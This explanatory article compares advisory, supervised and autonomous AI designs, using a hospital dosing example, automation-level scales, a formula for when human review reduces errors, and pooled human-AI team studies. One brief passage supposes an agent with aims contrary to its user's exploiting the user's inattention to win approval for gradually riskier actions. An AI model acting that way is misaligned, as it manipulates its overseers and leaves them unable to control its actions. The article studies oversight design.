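# AI that advises and AI that acts: which design is safer, and what human review adds

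## What it means for an AI to advise or to act

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can recommend a course of action to a person, who then decides, or it can decide and act itself. Doctors consult medical expert systems, judges read a computer's estimate of the chance that a defendant will offend again, and some drivers sit behind the wheel of a car that steers itself. Developers can often build the same system in either form, and people concerned with safety frequently favour the advisory one. They reason that a person will make up for the AI's weaknesses, and that a period of giving advice will provide what developers need to build a safe system that acts alone.

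When human experts work with AI predictions, the AI usually acts as an adviser. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call this the dominant paradigm, and they give a legal and ethical reason for keeping people involved, which is that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can be held accountable for a decision. The underlying problem is much older than today's AI. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the American aviation authority's design standard, defines automation as a device or system doing independently what a human used to do. By that definition, even a system that only recommends has automated the work of arriving at an answer.

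### Four questions inside the word "autonomy"

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an AI agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without its user's involvement. An agent here is software that takes actions in an environment, such as clicking a button on a web page. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, written by a committee advising on American military systems, calls for specifying whom a system is autonomous from and what it is autonomous to do. For example, space hardware that shuts itself down when it detects a fault has high autonomy for that action, regardless of how much autonomy it has otherwise.

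The distinction between an AI that advises and one that acts combines four separate questions: who proposes an action, who decides on it, who executes it, and who can stop or reverse it.

A hospital might use a system to calculate each patient's dose of a blood thinner from their weight, kidney function and latest blood tests. Too much of the drug can cause bleeding, and too little lets clots form. The hospital can turn the calculated dose into treatment in several ways.

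In an *advisory design*, the AI recommends and a person decides and carries out the decision. The dose appears on a screen, and nothing happens until a doctor prescribes it, or something else, and a nurse sets the pump. In a *supervised design*, the AI acts, and a person either approves each action or watches and can intervene. The system places an order in a queue, then sends it to the pump either once a doctor approves it or after ten minutes unless a doctor cancels it. In an *autonomous design*, the AI decides and acts without a person approving each action, so the system orders the dose and the pump delivers it. *Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Closed Loop Devices* (Wingert, Lee and Cannesson, 2021) reviews real devices of this kind in anaesthesia, in which a computer adjusts the drug according to measurements from the patient.

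| Design | Who proposes the dose | Who decides | Who executes | Who can stop or reverse it | If the doctor does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory | AI | Doctor | Hospital staff | Doctor and nurse | No dose |
| Supervised, with approval | AI | AI selects, doctor approves | AI | Doctor, before and during the infusion | The order waits |
| Supervised, with a veto | AI | AI, unless the doctor objects | AI | Doctor, before and during the infusion | The patient receives the dose |
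| Autonomous | AI | AI | AI | Anyone who notices in time | The patient receives the dose |

The last column is a useful test when a product's description is vague. If a doctor is called away to an emergency, the patient goes untreated under the first two arrangements and is treated, perhaps wrongly, under the other two. Which outcome is worse depends on the drug and the patient, not on whether the product is called "advisory".

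Stopping an action is different from reversing it. A nurse can halt an infusion in a second, but the drug already in the patient's blood stays there until the body clears it or an antidote works. An off-switch can therefore prevent further harm, but it does little about harm already done. It also doesn't make a design supervised. Feng and colleagues include an emergency off-switch even at their highest level of autonomy, where the user can otherwise only read the activity logs. Supervision requires someone whose job is to watch the system and who can act on what they see.

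None of the four answers depends on how capable the AI is. As Feng and colleagues stress, developers can require a very capable agent to consult its user before every step, and can let a mediocre one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) note in *Choose Your Agent* that the programming agent Claude Code, for example, has one mode for planning, one that asks before it edits and one that edits automatically. In their study, people bargained with the help of an AI adviser, coach or delegate. The AI does not have to propose first, since with the coach the person makes a proposal and the AI criticises it before it is sent to the other side.

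### When approval becomes automatic

The table shows who has authority, but people do not always use it. Suppose a doctor on a busy ward approves all 150 orders queued during a shift without opening any patient's results. Every dose the AI selects then reaches a patient, including the wrong ones, just as it would if no approval were required. The supervised design has in effect become autonomous, although the doctor's name is still on each order and the doctor still takes the blame for errors.

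Feng and colleagues call this rubber stamping. Some AI companies' safety frameworks treat an agent's ability to complete a dangerous task alone as a warning sign. Feng and colleagues argue that an agent that fails alone but succeeds once its user gives a simple approval carries similar risks, and that testing the agent by itself would miss them. They also suggest that an agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit the user's inattention and gradually get them to approve riskier actions.

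The National Academies cite five conditions for a person's approval to count as control, which Boardman and Butcher set out in 2019 in work for NATO. The person needs freedom of choice, the ability to affect what the system does, time to engage with it, enough understanding of the situation, and the ability to predict how the system will behave and what effects its surroundings will have. An "approve" button provides the first two at most. The doctor with 150 orders lacks the time. A doctor who sees the dose but not the kidney test behind it lacks the understanding, even with enough time. The ten-minute veto also fails if the only doctor entitled to use it is in the operating theatre.

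An advisory AI can also end up making the decisions in practice, because of *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when it is wrong. A doctor who prescribes whatever dose appears on the screen still formally decides and acts, but the patient gets the AI's dose every time. Having to write the prescription may or may not prompt the doctor to check the dose. The formal design is therefore a poor guide to safety until someone has observed how people behave within it.

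The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) described automation as creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". The description was of operators of automated systems in general, but it fits a doctor approving a learned model's queue of doses reasonably well.

### The levels-of-automation scale

Most later attempts to grade autonomy derive from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The report studied how people and computers might share control of remotely operated vehicles that search the sea floor and handle objects there. Fully autonomous robots were beyond the technology of the time, so the practical question was how much a computer should help a human operator. Until then, engineers had tended to assign each task to whichever was better at it, the person or the machine. A well-known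 1951 list by Fitts, for example, gave improvisation and judgment to people, and quick responses and deductive reasoning to machines. Sheridan later explained in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that the report's scale was meant to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not.

It has ten levels. The table below applies them to the hospital example, in the condensed form that later writers usually give.

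| Level | What the system does | Design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the doctor does everything | No AI |
| 2 | Lists the possible doses | Advisory |
| 3 | Narrows the list to a few | Advisory |
| 4 | Recommends one dose | Advisory |
| 5 | Orders that dose if the doctor approves | Supervised |
| 6 | Orders it unless the doctor objects within a set time | Supervised |
| 7 | Orders it, then always tells the doctor | Autonomous, unless someone watches and can still intervene |
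| 8 | Orders it, and tells the doctor only if asked | Autonomous |
| 9 | Orders it, and tells the doctor only if the system judges this necessary | Autonomous |
| 10 | Decides everything, with no part left for the doctor | Autonomous |

The steps between levels differ in kind. From level 2 to level 4, the system's proposals become narrower. Levels 5 and 6 concern consent, and level 6 is the first at which a doctor's silence leads to a dose. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in reporting. A single level number therefore combines several of the four questions, and it doesn't separately show whether an action can be reversed. A level-7 system whose effects a nurse can undo may well be safer than a level-5 system with irreversible effects.

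Critics also complained that the scale gave designers no guidance on which level to choose. Sheridan answered that the original paper was never meant to provide it. The idea of intermediate levels took hold slowly. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber still described the traditional approach as assigning each task wholly to the human or wholly to the machine. They presented the levels in between as a way to keep operators involved.

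Sheridan co-wrote the main revision of the older scale, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). The paper offers a framework for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, so a system is described by four settings rather than the single number used in the older scale.

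The dosing system could be built in two ways. In the first, software collects the blood tests, estimates the patient's risk of bleeding and recommends a dose, and a nurse then sets the pump by hand. Automation is high in gathering and analysis, moderate in deciding, and absent in acting. In the second, a nurse types in the test results, and the software calculates the dose and sets the pump. Automation is absent in gathering and high in the other three stages. The two versions are prone to different accidents. In the first, a doctor can question the dose, but if the software has picked up another patient's blood test, the recommendation will still look sensible. In the second, a typing error changes the dose the patient receives, and no one reviews it first.

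An AI that only advises can still be heavily automated. An advisory design restricts the AI at the stages of deciding and acting, but it can leave the two earlier stages entirely to the AI. The person who is supposed to check the recommendation then works from information that the AI has selected and interpreted. Parasuraman and colleagues made the broader point that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

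Recent schemes for AI agents keep the graded levels but put more emphasis on the user. Feng and colleagues name their five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting an organisation's own AI agents by risk, adopts these five roles and calls for stricter controls as autonomy rises. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, relate their own levels to the 1978 scale. They place AI assistants that only suggest at levels 2 to 4, AI that executes assigned tasks at 5 and 6, and the most autonomous systems at 8 to 10. They treat autonomy as dependent on the task, the context and the pattern of collaboration, so one system can operate at different levels at once. A hospital might let its software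 order routine fluids by itself but only recommend doses of the blood thinner.

### The case for keeping AI advisory

Three claims support the advisory design as a safety measure, and each can be true without the others.

One assumption is that people catch the AI's errors. Berger and colleagues note a broad social expectation that humans will audit what AI systems produce, and European law calls for human oversight of high-stakes applications. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) describe the arrangement in four steps: a case arrives, the AI suggests an action, the person decides, and a result follows. Any safety the person adds must come from the third step, where they can *override* the AI by departing from its recommendation or stopping its action. That safety depends partly on the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that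 the person corrects. It also depends on the false override rate, the share of the AI's correct outputs that the person replaces with a wrong decision, as when a doctor changes a correct dose to a wrong one.

Whether the person's contribution is large enough depends on the comparison. *Augmentation* means that the human with the AI does better than the human alone. *Complementarity* means that the human with the AI does better than either of them alone. Suppose that doctors choose a wrong dose in 10 cases out of 100, the AI in 4, and doctors with the AI's advice in 6. This is augmentation but not complementarity, because the doctors improve with the advice but still make more errors than the AI alone. A hospital would have good reason to buy the system, but keeping doctors in charge of each dose would lead to two more errors per hundred cases than letting the AI decide. The National Academies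 committee observed that people generally assume human-AI teams will do better than either the human or the AI alone. It judged that they will do so only if people can understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions from its input, and exert control in time.

Many people also believe that an AI that only advises can do less harm. A wrong dose on a screen hurts nobody until someone acts on it, and Feng and colleagues consider their lowest level of autonomy well suited to high-stakes work largely for this reason. The doctor may refuse the dose, and the software has no connection to the pump. Either protection can fail without the other. Feng and colleagues similarly separate autonomy from what they call agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which an agent's tools limit. A program that can only do arithmetic may run all day unsupervised and remain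 nearly harmless. An AI adviser has few tools of its own, but the people who listen to it have many, so whether it can do less harm depends on how much it could bring about through them.

The remaining claim is that an advisory period helps to train a safe autonomous system. Every recommendation can leave a record of the patient's data, the dose the AI proposed, the dose the doctor chose and what happened next. Developers hope to use thousands of these records to find where the AI goes wrong, correct it, and judge when it no longer needs the doctor. On this view, the advisory design is a stage on the way to an autonomous one, and the records need to show how the AI would have done without the doctor.

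## Estimating how much safety a human reviewer adds

### What a person can contribute

A reviewer can make an AI's decisions safer only by contributing something the AI lacks, which is often information. For example, the hospital's dosing software works only from the patient's record. The doctor may have learned at the bedside that the patient had two falls last week, which aren't in the record and make bleeding more dangerous.

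*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models a decision-maker who has private information of this kind and also receives advice from an AI. When much of the AI's information is redundant given what the person already knows, advice can make people's decisions worse, because they treat it as independent of their own evidence. A doctor who is worried by a kidney test, and then sees the software recommend a low dose because of the same test, may count the test twice and prescribe too little. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) proposes testing whether human decisions contain information that the AI does not use. A hospital could take cases in which the software gave the same recommendation and check whether the doctors' own judgments still distinguish those where it was right from those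 where it was wrong.

People and AI also make different errors when they see the same thing. Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, asked 136 laypeople and four AI models from late 2025 to tell genuine photographs of the sort used in consumer disputes from AI-generated ones. One fake showed burnt toast beside freshly diced tomatoes. All four models confidently called it real, but a participant rejected it because nobody would serve burnt food with fresh tomatoes. However, the laypeople also took 36% of the genuine photographs for fakes, a mistake the models never made. A reviewer who errs differently from the AI can therefore correct some of its mistakes but can also introduce new ones.

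Human reviewers can also recognise cases that the AI's method doesn't fit. Researchers call these "broken leg" cases, after an example that the psychologist Paul Meehl gave in 1954. A formula predicts that a professor will probably go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg will ignore the prediction. The danger is that people see too many exceptions. A doctor who thinks every third patient is an exception will override many correct doses to catch a few wrong ones.

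A person can also refuse a wrongful order. Suppose the managers of a hospital short of beds set its software to recommend discharging patients a day earlier than is safe. An audit against the managers' instructions would find no errors, but a doctor can still decline to sign the discharge. The hospital can count that refusal as a correction only if it defines a wrong decision by its effect on the patient. Doctors also need organisational protection, because one who expects to lose her job for refusing may well sign. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) lists such protection, along with time and expertise, among the things that reviewers need for independent judgment.

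### The team's error rate

How much safety a human reviewer adds depends on three rates: the AI's error rate (*e*), the catch rate (*c*), which is the share of the AI's errors that the reviewer corrects, and the false override rate (*v*), which is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer replaces with wrong ones. An error counts as caught only if the reviewer's final decision is correct, so a doctor who rejects a wrong dose but prescribes another wrong dose has not caught the error.

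*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a paper on software that reads financial documents, recommends recording three outcomes separately: errors the reviewer corrected, errors the reviewer accepted, and correct outputs the reviewer needlessly changed. It adds a fourth category for ambiguous cases that the reviewer passes to someone else. Those cases belong in the calculation only after someone has decided them.

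The team makes two kinds of wrong decision. Some are AI errors that the reviewer missed, which make up a share *e*(1 − *c*) of all cases. The others are errors that the reviewer introduced, a share (1 − *e*)*v*. Adding them gives

team error rate = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*v*

Review reduces the number of errors when this total is smaller than *e*. That happens when *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*v*, or equivalently when

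*c*/*v* > (1 − *e*)/*e*

The right-hand side is the number of correct outputs the AI produces for every wrong one. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases, that number is 95/5, or 19, so the reviewer's catch rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the catch rate must be more than 99 times the false override rate.

If a reviewer approves everything, *c* and *v* are both 0, and the formula gives *e*, the AI's own error rate. A perfect reviewer has *c* = 100% and *v* = 0, which reduces the error rate to zero. Some analyses assume a perfect reviewer. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) does so explicitly, to study which cases a system should send for review. This assumption is reasonable for comparing ways to allocate a review budget, but it makes human review look beneficial whatever the AI's error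 rate.

Suppose a doctor reviews 10,000 doses, with a catch rate of 40% and a false override rate of 2%. Both rates are illustrative.

| Out of 10,000 decisions | AI wrong in 5% | AI wrong in 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Errors if the AI acts alone | 500 | 100 |
| AI errors the doctor corrects | 200 | 40 |
| AI errors that remain | 300 | 60 |
| Correct doses the doctor makes wrong | 190 | 198 |
| Errors with the doctor reviewing | 490 | 258 |

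With the weaker AI, the doctor prevents 200 errors and introduces 190, so review helps slightly. The better AI makes only 100 errors, but the doctor still wrongly changes 2% of its many correct doses. Review then more than doubles the number of errors, even though the doctor is as skilled as before. Review reduces errors only when the AI is wrong in more than about 4.8% of cases.

Real reviewers' rates would change as the AI improved. They might learn to trust it and override it less, which would help. To break even at an AI error rate of 1% with the same catch rate, the doctor would have to cut false overrides from 2% to about 0.4%. But the catch rate could also fall, because the remaining errors might be harder to spot and people tend to check less carefully when errors are rare. Amin and colleagues reach a similar conclusion using a different method. In their model, letting the AI decide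 alone eventually becomes the best arrangement if the AI keeps improving and people don't get better at using it. Both results depend on people not getting better, so they support training reviewers as much as removing them.

A reviewer can also become useful again by intervening less. Suppose the doctor overrides only glaring mistakes. The share of the AI's errors that the doctor catches falls from 40% to 20%, but the share of correct doses that the doctor spoils falls from 2% to 0.1%. At an AI error rate of 1%, the team then makes about 90 errors per 10,000 doses, compared with 100 for the AI alone.

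This approach has some theoretical support. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) consider fixed rules for combining the probability estimates of two or more decision-makers, such as following whichever is more confident. They assume that the estimates are calibrated, so that events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time. Even then, any rule that does not essentially always follow the same decision-maker will in some situations do worse than the least accurate of them. The arrangement they find promising is for one party to identify the other's obvious errors.

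Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, offer a check on the formula. They record whether the clinician's first answer, the AI's answer and the final decision were right in each case. They prove that the team outperforms both the clinician and the AI exactly when two inequalities hold. The inequality for outperforming the AI can be rearranged to *ec* > (1 − *e*)*v*, the condition derived above. The other requires the advice to turn more of the clinician's wrong answers right than right answers wrong.

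They also publish counts from seven clinical studies, two of which show that a catch rate means little by itself. Radiologists reading knee scans corrected 66% of the AI's errors, while endoscopists examining bowel lesions corrected only 42%. Yet the radiologists did worse than their AI, while the endoscopists did better than theirs. The radiologists had also replaced 20% of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, compared with 5.5% for the endoscopists.

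In four of the seven studies, including the knee scans, the team did worse than the AI. In all four, clinicians kept a wrong first answer against a correct AI several times as often as they gave up a right answer for the AI's wrong one. In the knee-scan study, they did the first 238 times and the second 21 times. Campagner and colleagues suspect a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it, but their counts suggest stubbornness at least as much.

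### When some errors cost more than others

Wrong decisions rarely do equal harm, though the analysis so far has counted them equally. The difference matters most when a reviewer can only veto the AI and send the case to a safe default. Suppose the default is to hold the order until a second doctor looks at it. For a patient who takes a blood thinner as a routine precaution, a short delay usually does far less harm than an overdose.

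If a false override does a tenth as much harm as an AI error, the 190 false overrides at an AI error rate of 5% count as 19 errors. The team's weighted total is then 300 + 19 = 319, against 500 for the AI alone. At an error rate of 1%, the total is about 80 against 100, so the reviewer reduces the harm by a fifth despite more than doubling the number of errors. Correctly vetoing a dose may also cause a delay. Counting each correct veto as a tenth of an error raises the team's totals to 339 and about 84, still below the totals for the AI alone.

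If *k* is the cost of a false override relative to an AI error, the condition for review to help becomes

*c*/*v* > *k*(1 − *e*)/*e*

With *k* at one tenth, the doctor's 20-to-1 ratio is good enough until the AI's error rate falls to about 0.5%. This is the case for keeping a human veto over a very accurate AI, and it depends on the default being safe. For a patient with a clot in the lungs, withholding the blood thinner may be worse than giving a slightly wrong dose. If each false override did twice as much harm as an AI error, the team's total harm at an error rate of 5% would be 680, compared with 500 for the AI alone, and the hospital would do better without the veto.

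Review also takes time. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) object that the usual test of whether a team outperforms its members ignores the size of the gain and the effort it takes. With equal costs and an AI error rate of 5%, the doctor in the example prevents a net 10 errors in 10,000 reviews. At three minutes a review, each error avoided takes 50 hours of a doctor's time. That may be worth it to prevent a fatal overdose, but a hospital could probably prevent more harm by spending those hours elsewhere.

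### Why two average error rates cannot be multiplied

Hospitals rarely know the catch rate for a new AI, and estimating it from the reviewer's general skill can make review look safer than it is. Suppose the AI is wrong in 5% of cases and the doctor missed 10% of the errors in a training exercise. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that 0.5% of cases will stay wrong. But the exercise may have used misplaced decimal points, which are easy to see, while the AI's wrong doses look plausible. If the doctor misses 60% of the AI's errors, 3% of cases stay wrong, six times the estimate. False overrides would add to both figures.

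Multiplication works only if the doctor is no more likely to miss an error when the AI made it. Often the doctor's and the AI's errors are correlated, meaning that they tend to occur in the same cases. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) describes several causes. Some cases are hard for everyone. A language model trained on medical texts may absorb the habits of thought that mislead doctors. Either party may also copy the other. In a trial the paper cites, the model's answer included all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when the model answered second, against 3% when it answered first.

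Developing systems separately does not guarantee that their errors will be independent either. Amoei and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 independently written versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

In medical diagnosis, physicians can catch some of a language model's errors, but fewer than their overall error rate suggests. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared physicians with five language models of the GPT-4 generation on 2,133 written cases. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician still named it in 30% to 38% of cases, depending on the model. Physicians therefore missed the diagnosis in 62% to 70% of the cases that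 a model missed, compared with 49% of all cases. Multiplying a model's miss rate by the physicians' overall miss rate would underestimate how often both miss the diagnosis.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a much smaller comparison, in which a majority of senior physicians, working unaided, got 23 of 40 cases right. The language model got only four wrong, and a majority of the senior physicians got those four wrong too. Four cases are too few for a reliable rate, but a hospital relying on senior staff to catch this model's errors would have reason to worry.

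Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much correlation limits the benefit of combining people and machines. They collected about 29,000 classifications from 145 people, who assigned the object in each distorted photograph to one of 16 categories, such as "bear" or "oven". Five image-recognition networks classified the same pictures. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how strongly each person or network favoured each category, and to combine the judgments of two classifiers into one answer.

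The model also estimated the correlation *ρ* between the judgments of each pair's members, where 0 means that the judgments vary independently and 1 means that they vary together perfectly. It was about 0.4 for a person and a machine, 0.7 for two people, and between 0.65 and 0.75 for two machines. For two equally good classifiers, the model's equations imply that the pair separates the right category from the wrong ones √(2/(1 + *ρ*)) times as well as one member alone. The second classifier improves this separation by about 20% when the correlation is 0.4, by only 8% when it is 0.7, and not at all when it is 1. These percentages describe signal strength, and accuracy does not rise by the same amount.

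Low correlation did not always make the mixed pair the best choice. Steyvers and colleagues counted a person and a machine as complementary only if together they beat both a pair of people and a pair of machines. This happened only in a fairly narrow range where the person and the machine were about equally accurate. Their equations predict a wider range if human and machine judgments are uncorrelated, but still a limited one, because a much weaker partner adds little even when its judgments are independent.

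The experiment also combined judgments in a way that a doctor at a screen cannot, using a statistical model that had learned from cases with known answers how much weight to give each classifier's confidence. A reviewer has to guess when the AI is wrong, and may guess badly. The results show how much useful information the two sets of judgments contain, which is probably more than a reviewer will extract.

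A second AI may add less safety than a human reviewer, even if it costs less, because it is more likely to make the same mistakes as the first. The four models that Tan and colleagues tested detected an average of 44% of the fake photographs. If their errors had been independent, all four would have missed the same fake about 10% of the time, but they all missed 39% of the fakes. Whether one model judged a picture correctly was strongly correlated with whether another did (0.66 to 0.84), and much less so with whether people did (0.26 to 0.34). *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI systems that review AI-written code. As the errors of two checkers become more correlated, the share of errors that both miss approaches the share that one would miss alone.

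Amoei and colleagues propose that before adopting a model, each hospital measure how often the model and its clinicians are wrong about the same cases. Clinicians diagnose a set of cases without seeing the model's answers, and the model diagnoses the same cases. In the paper's invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 8%, only the model in 6%, and both in 1.5%. The overall error rates are therefore 9.5% for clinicians and 7.5% for the model. If these errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.71% of cases rather than 1.5%. The clinicians are wrong in a fifth of the cases that the model gets wrong, so if they stuck to their first judgments, they could catch at most 80% of its errors, not the 90.5% that their overall accuracy suggests.

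An average can also hide the errors that matter most. A doctor who catches nearly every trivial error but misses the fatal ones has a high catch rate but adds little safety. Amoei and colleagues therefore call for a separate, stricter limit on shared errors in cases where serious harm is possible. Such cases are rare, so the limit is hard to check. If a serious outcome occurs in about 1% of cases, a hospital needs to examine roughly 1,000 cases to find ten serious outcomes.

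## Measuring people, the AI and the two together

To find out how its doctors and AI perform, alone and together, a hospital needs a test with three arms. Doctors decide a set of cases without the AI, the AI decides the same cases by itself, and doctors decide them with the AI's recommendation. Researchers often skip the AI-only arm. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, collected 1,955 comparisons between people working with generative AI and people working alone, and only 171 included a score for the AI by itself. Without that score, a hospital could show that the AI helps its doctors but miss that the AI does better alone than with them.

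### Running the three-arm test

Doctors alone, the AI alone, and doctors using the AI should all be tested on the same cases, since otherwise one arm may get easier patients. But doctors remember cases they have already decided, so the hospital should divide its doctors at random. For each case, some doctors decide with the AI's recommendation and others without it, and no doctor sees a case twice. The software records a recommendation for every case, even when no doctor sees it. Specialists who don't know what the AI recommended then decide which dose was right.

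Accuracy alone is a poor summary of the results. Suppose two wards each test the software on 1,000 cases, and it is wrong in 50 cases on each ward.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors | 50 | 50 |
| AI errors the doctors corrected | 20 | 0 |
| Correct doses the doctors made wrong | 20 | 0 |
| Wrong final doses | 50 | 50 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 0% |
| False override rate | 2.1% | 0% |

Both wards reach 95% accuracy, the same as the AI alone. The doctors in Ward A are correcting real errors, while those in Ward B may be approving everything without reading it. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two wards, so a hospital also needs the catch rate and the false override rate.

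The arm without AI also helps to explain a low catch rate. If doctors with the AI's advice choose the right dose in only 40% of the cases that the AI gets wrong, while unaided doctors do so in 60%, the advice has prevented a third of the correct choices doctors could have made. If unaided doctors also manage only 40%, those cases are hard for doctors even without the AI, and a better screen layout won't help much.

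Measuring a catch rate takes a large sample, because only the AI's errors count towards it. With 50 errors, a measured catch rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 54%. A hospital can add cases that the AI is known to get wrong, but doctors who meet many errors may check more carefully than they would on the ward.

Small differences in how researchers treat a study's groups can also produce a false result. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) describes two such errors, which the researchers found and corrected in their own data. One set of questions asked for four true-or-false answers. The researchers' program discarded answers in the wrong format, which removed 25.8% of the unaided raters' answers but only 0.08% of those from one aided group, whose screen enforced the format. This accounted for most of that group's apparent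 advantage. On another set, older answers without a label were mistakenly included in the unaided group, giving it about seven answers per question, compared with three in the other groups. This made the unaided group look stronger than it was, because the researchers used each group's most common answer, and larger panels vote more accurately.

### What the pooled experiments found

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023. They yielded 370 effect sizes because many of them tested several versions of a system or used several measures of performance.

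Some of the experiments measured accuracy and others measured error or quality, so the researchers converted every result to a common scale called Hedges' *g*:

*g* = *J* × (team's mean score − baseline's mean score) / *s*

Here *s* is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary between participants. *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples, which tend to exaggerate differences. A positive *g* means the team beat the baseline. By convention, researchers call an effect of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

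People with AI did better than people alone, with a *g* of +0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, with a *g* of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). On average, the experiments showed augmentation but not complementarity (the researchers' term is "synergy").

The practical size of the −0.23 effect depends on how much the participants' accuracy varies. It amounts to about 2.3 percentage points of accuracy if the standard deviation is 10 points, and about 0.7 if it is 3 points. A hospital therefore can't convert the pooled result into an expected number of wrong doses.

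The −0.23 figure also isn't a direct basis for deciding whether to keep a human reviewer over an AI. That decision requires comparing the person and AI together with the AI alone, even where people are better. The supplement to the 2024 paper gives an average of +0.30 for this comparison, but its confidence interval (−0.03 to 0.62) includes zero. Within that average, adding people to the AI helped a great deal where they were stronger alone, but made results worse where the AI was stronger.

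In 249 of the 370 comparisons, the AI outperformed people, and the team did worse on average than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). In the other 121, people outperformed the AI, and the team did better on average than either the AI alone or people alone (*g* = 0.46 relative to people). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same screen layout and equally accurate AI systems for different tasks.

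| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The arithmetic in the previous section fits this explanation. Both AI systems were wrong in 27% of cases, so in both tasks the catch rate had to be more than about 2.7 times the false override rate for people to improve on the AI. The bird-watchers' catch rate was high enough, but the review-checkers' was not. However, the AI's mistakes about birds may also have been easier to see.

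Averages like these predict little about a particular system, because about 98% of the variation among the results came from real differences between experiments rather than from chance in sampling participants. In the decision tasks that measured accuracy, the team beat both the person alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons, or 44%. A hospital has reason to doubt that its own team will do the same, particularly if its AI is better than its doctors, but it would have to run its own test to find out.

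Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, caution that most of these experiments predate today's leading language models and often used simple classifiers. The October 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues partly answers this objection. It covers only generative AI and shares almost no studies with the earlier review, yet it found the same pattern. Across 420 papers, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = +0.53, 0.45 to 0.61), but worse than whichever was better, people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35, −0.52 to −0.18).

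This second figure is based on the 171 comparisons that included the AI alone, from 54 experiments. Removing eight outlying experiments shrinks it to −0.20. These studies may also be unusual, since researchers who test the AI alone may differ from those who don't. The figure for people with AI against people alone has a different weakness, which is that gains were larger in smaller experiments. This can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The 2024 review had the same problem.

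In the 2024 review, the shortfall of people and AI working together, compared with the better of the two alone, shrank from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 to roughly zero in those from 2022 and 2023. Researchers might have been learning to design better teams. The newer result for generative AI, a shortfall of −0.35, gives no sign that this progress continued, although the studies are too different to compare directly.

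### Dividing the work

In most experiments, the AI answers the whole question and the person then makes the final choice. The person and the AI can instead each handle a different part of the task, or different cases. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that divided the work this way. Together, these gave an effect size (*g*) of +0.22 relative to the better of the person or the AI alone, but the interval (−0.42 to 0.87) is wide enough to include a substantial loss.

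In one experiment, physical therapists told an AI which features of a patient's movement mattered, and the AI then made the assessment. It was right in 93% of cases, compared with 87% for the AI without this help and 75% for the therapists alone. In another, an AI classified the images on which it expected to do better than a person and passed the rest to a person, a form of the deferral rules discussed later. Together they were 84% accurate, compared with 75% for the AI alone and 67% for people alone. In the third, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries people wrote themselves.

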